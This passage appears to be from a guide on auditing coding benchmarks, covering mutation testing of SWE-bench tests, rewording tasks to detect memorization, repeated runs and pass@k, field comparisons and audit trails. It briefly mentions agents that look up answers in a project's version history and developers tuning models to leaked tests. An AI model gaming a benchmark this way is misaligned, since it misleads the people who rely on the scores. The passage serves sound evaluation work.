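The previous steps look for wrong programs. *Mutation testing* measures the tests themselves. The designer makes many copies of a program, plants one small fault in each and runs the tests on every copy. A faulty copy is called a *mutant*. The tests *kill* a mutant if at least one of them fails, and otherwise the mutant *survives*. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests kill:

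$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{mutants planted}}$$

The two original tests for `split_bill` divide 100 cents among 4 people and 90 among 3. Here are four mutants of the function:

| Change | Result for 100 cents and 4 people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply instead of dividing | 400, 400, 400, 400 | Killed |
| Return one share too many | 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 | Killed |
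| Round up instead of down | 25, 25, 25, 25 | Survives |
| Don't round at all | 25.0, 25.0, 25.0, 25.0 | Survives |

The last mutant survives because Python treats 25.0 and 25 as equal. The mutation score is 2 out of 4, or 50%, but the surviving mutants are more informative because the designer can use them to find the missing test. The third mutant, which rounds up, passes both tests, so neither test has a remainder. A test that splits 100 cents among 3 people would catch it, because the mutant would return 34, 34 and 34, which adds up to 102.

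Designers normally plant faults in the reference solution. For example, a correct bill splitter has a line that distributes the leftover cents. Deleting that line turns the program back into the faulty `split_bill`, which passes both tests.

Some changes don't alter what a program does. Writing `people * [share]` instead of `[share] * people` gives the same list, so no test can kill that mutant, and the designer has to remove it before calculating the score. The designer also has to check the tests, because a test that rejects every program would kill every mutant. Egashira and colleagues graded tests written by models using a median of 67 planted faults per program. Before grading, they discarded any test that failed on the correct program. They also ran the tests three times and removed those whose results changed.

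Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, applied mutation testing to the gold patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A program made 32 kinds of mechanical change, such as swapping "and" for "or". GPT-5 mini also wrote ten variants per task, each meant to look like a plausible developer mistake. It had access to the tests, so it could target what they missed. The researchers then removed variants that seemed to behave like the original.

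In 385 tasks (77%), at least one faulty variant passed all the tests. Mechanical changes passed in only 50 tasks, while GPT-5 mini's variants passed in 380. The tests are therefore fairly good at catching random slips but much worse at catching mistakes designed to get past them. Over half of the variants that passed changed a condition, which is where programs usually handle edge cases.

The researchers examined 77 of the affected tasks to find out what the tests lacked. In 43, the tests used too few inputs. For example, one Django fix passes several security settings to a database program, but the test uses only one. In 15 tasks, the tests skipped a path through the code that the fix had changed, and in 13 they ran the right code but checked too little of the result. The remaining 6 needed a particular environment.

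Agents may never make these mistakes, so the 77% doesn't mean that most passing patches are wrong. A model also did some of the filtering, so a few of the surviving faults may be harmless. The researchers could write new tests that met their standards for only 211 tasks. With those tests, the scores of the ten best agents fell by 4.2 to 9.0%. Yu, Cao and colleagues, who also used planted faults, strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks and found larger drops.

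Mutation testing mainly requires computing time. Up to 320 mechanical variants and ten from the model for each of 500 tasks could mean 165,000 runs of the tests. *STMutants* (2026) notes that the score gives all faults equal weight, whether they lose a cent or a database. Mutation testing also can't plant a fault in code that was never written, so if the reference solution doesn't handle refunds, no mutant will show that the tests don't check them either.

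Tests that are too strict can also produce a high mutation score, so Li, Xu and colleagues ran their new tests on harmless variants of the gold patch, as Yu, Cao and colleagues had done, and discarded any test that rejected a variant.

### Reword the tasks

A model that has memorized a task may fail a slightly different version of it. The designer can test for this by changing names, numbers and wording while keeping the difficulty the same, then running the model again. The difference between the two scores shows how much memorization affected the original score, which a memory probe does not measure.

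JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, trained models on benchmark tasks. The models improved dramatically on those tasks, but the gains often didn't carry over to slightly different tasks in the same codebase.

Rewording can also make a task harder by accident, so the designer needs to compare the drop in score on old tasks with the drop on tasks written after the model's training. If rewording lowers the score by 12 points on the old tasks and 4 points on the new ones, the 8-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how much familiarity with the old tasks helped. This method requires new tasks, which take a lot of work to write, and it doesn't detect when a model has learned the general solution from seeing the original.

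Agents that look up answers while they work need a different remedy, such as blocking access to the project's version history. Superconductor, which sells tools for coding agents, did this, and an agent called Composer 2.5 fell from 8th to 16th place.

### Repeat the runs

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Pass@1* is the average success rate of a single attempt. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts, and *pass^k* is the share that it solves in all *k*.

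If a model has the same chance *q* of solving a task on each attempt, then for that task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-q)^k \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = q^k$$

If one model always solves the same half of the tasks and another has a 50% chance on each, both have a pass@1 of 50%. But if each task is attempted five times, the first model solves 50% of the tasks on all five attempts, while the second does so on only about 3%. A company that wants an agent to work unattended should strongly prefer the first.

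Real agents fall between these extremes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated 32 checks five times with GLM-5.1, which passed 15 every time, failed one every time and varied on the other 16. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), requiring models to solve a task in all three attempts, rather than at least one, cut their scores by a factor of two to three.

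Single runs are also unreliable for comparing agents. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point one. Some leaderboards now require repeated runs, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, which requires at least five public attempts per task (*DeltaSelect*, 2026).

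More runs show which agent is better on the tested tasks, but they provide little evidence about other tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined 16 models on 99 problems and calculated that even unlimited repeats would narrow the uncertainty by only 14% for the median model. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems, so new problems would help more.

Repeated runs also don't reveal mistakes that happen every time. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes agents that fail in the same way each time without detecting the failure. `split_bill` loses the same cent on every run, but its two tests still pass.

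### Compare scores with real use

Finally, the designer checks whether models with higher scores produce better results in actual work. This can reveal that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, even if it grades every solution correctly. It is hard to choose an outcome that can vary enough to show a difference. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compared scores with the share of pull requests that projects merged. The projects had merged almost all of them, so a better model could barely raise that share, and the researchers also had to look at other outcomes.

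A company can avoid some of the problems with field data by assigning models to tasks at random, so that the better model doesn't get the harder work. But the results still depend on whether people use the tools. The same paper mentions a trial in which only 44% of the developers who were offered an AI tool adopted it within 29 weeks. If the tool helps only those who use it, the average effect across everyone offered it is 44% of the effect on users, and the trial needs about five times as many people to detect it as it would if everyone used the tool.

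### Publish an audit trail

Customers can't judge a score if the designer keeps the results of these checks private. In an article accepted by the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra therefore proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, what hidden details the tests require, what the designer did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the designer would publish a separate score for them. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks.

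Wu and colleagues propose a more detailed record for each verdict on a patch. It would cover who wrote the tests, whether the model saw them, what behavior they check, where the expected answers come from, whether the tests ran properly and how reviewers settled disputes. They cite an older PHP benchmark as a case where the tests did not run properly, because the program under test helped to grade itself.

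Outsiders auditing a held-out test suite need to see the tests to check whether they are fair, but published tests can end up in training data. Private tests also leak, though more slowly. Running a company's model usually means sending the company the tasks, and a developer who submits many versions and keeps the best one learns about the tests from the scores alone.

As a compromise, the designer can publish the benchmark's design, the review results for each task and a few sample tasks, and keep the other tasks private until replacing them. The designer can also keep a second private set and use it only once or twice a year. If scores rise on the regular set but not on the second, the regular set has probably leaked or developers have tuned their models to it.
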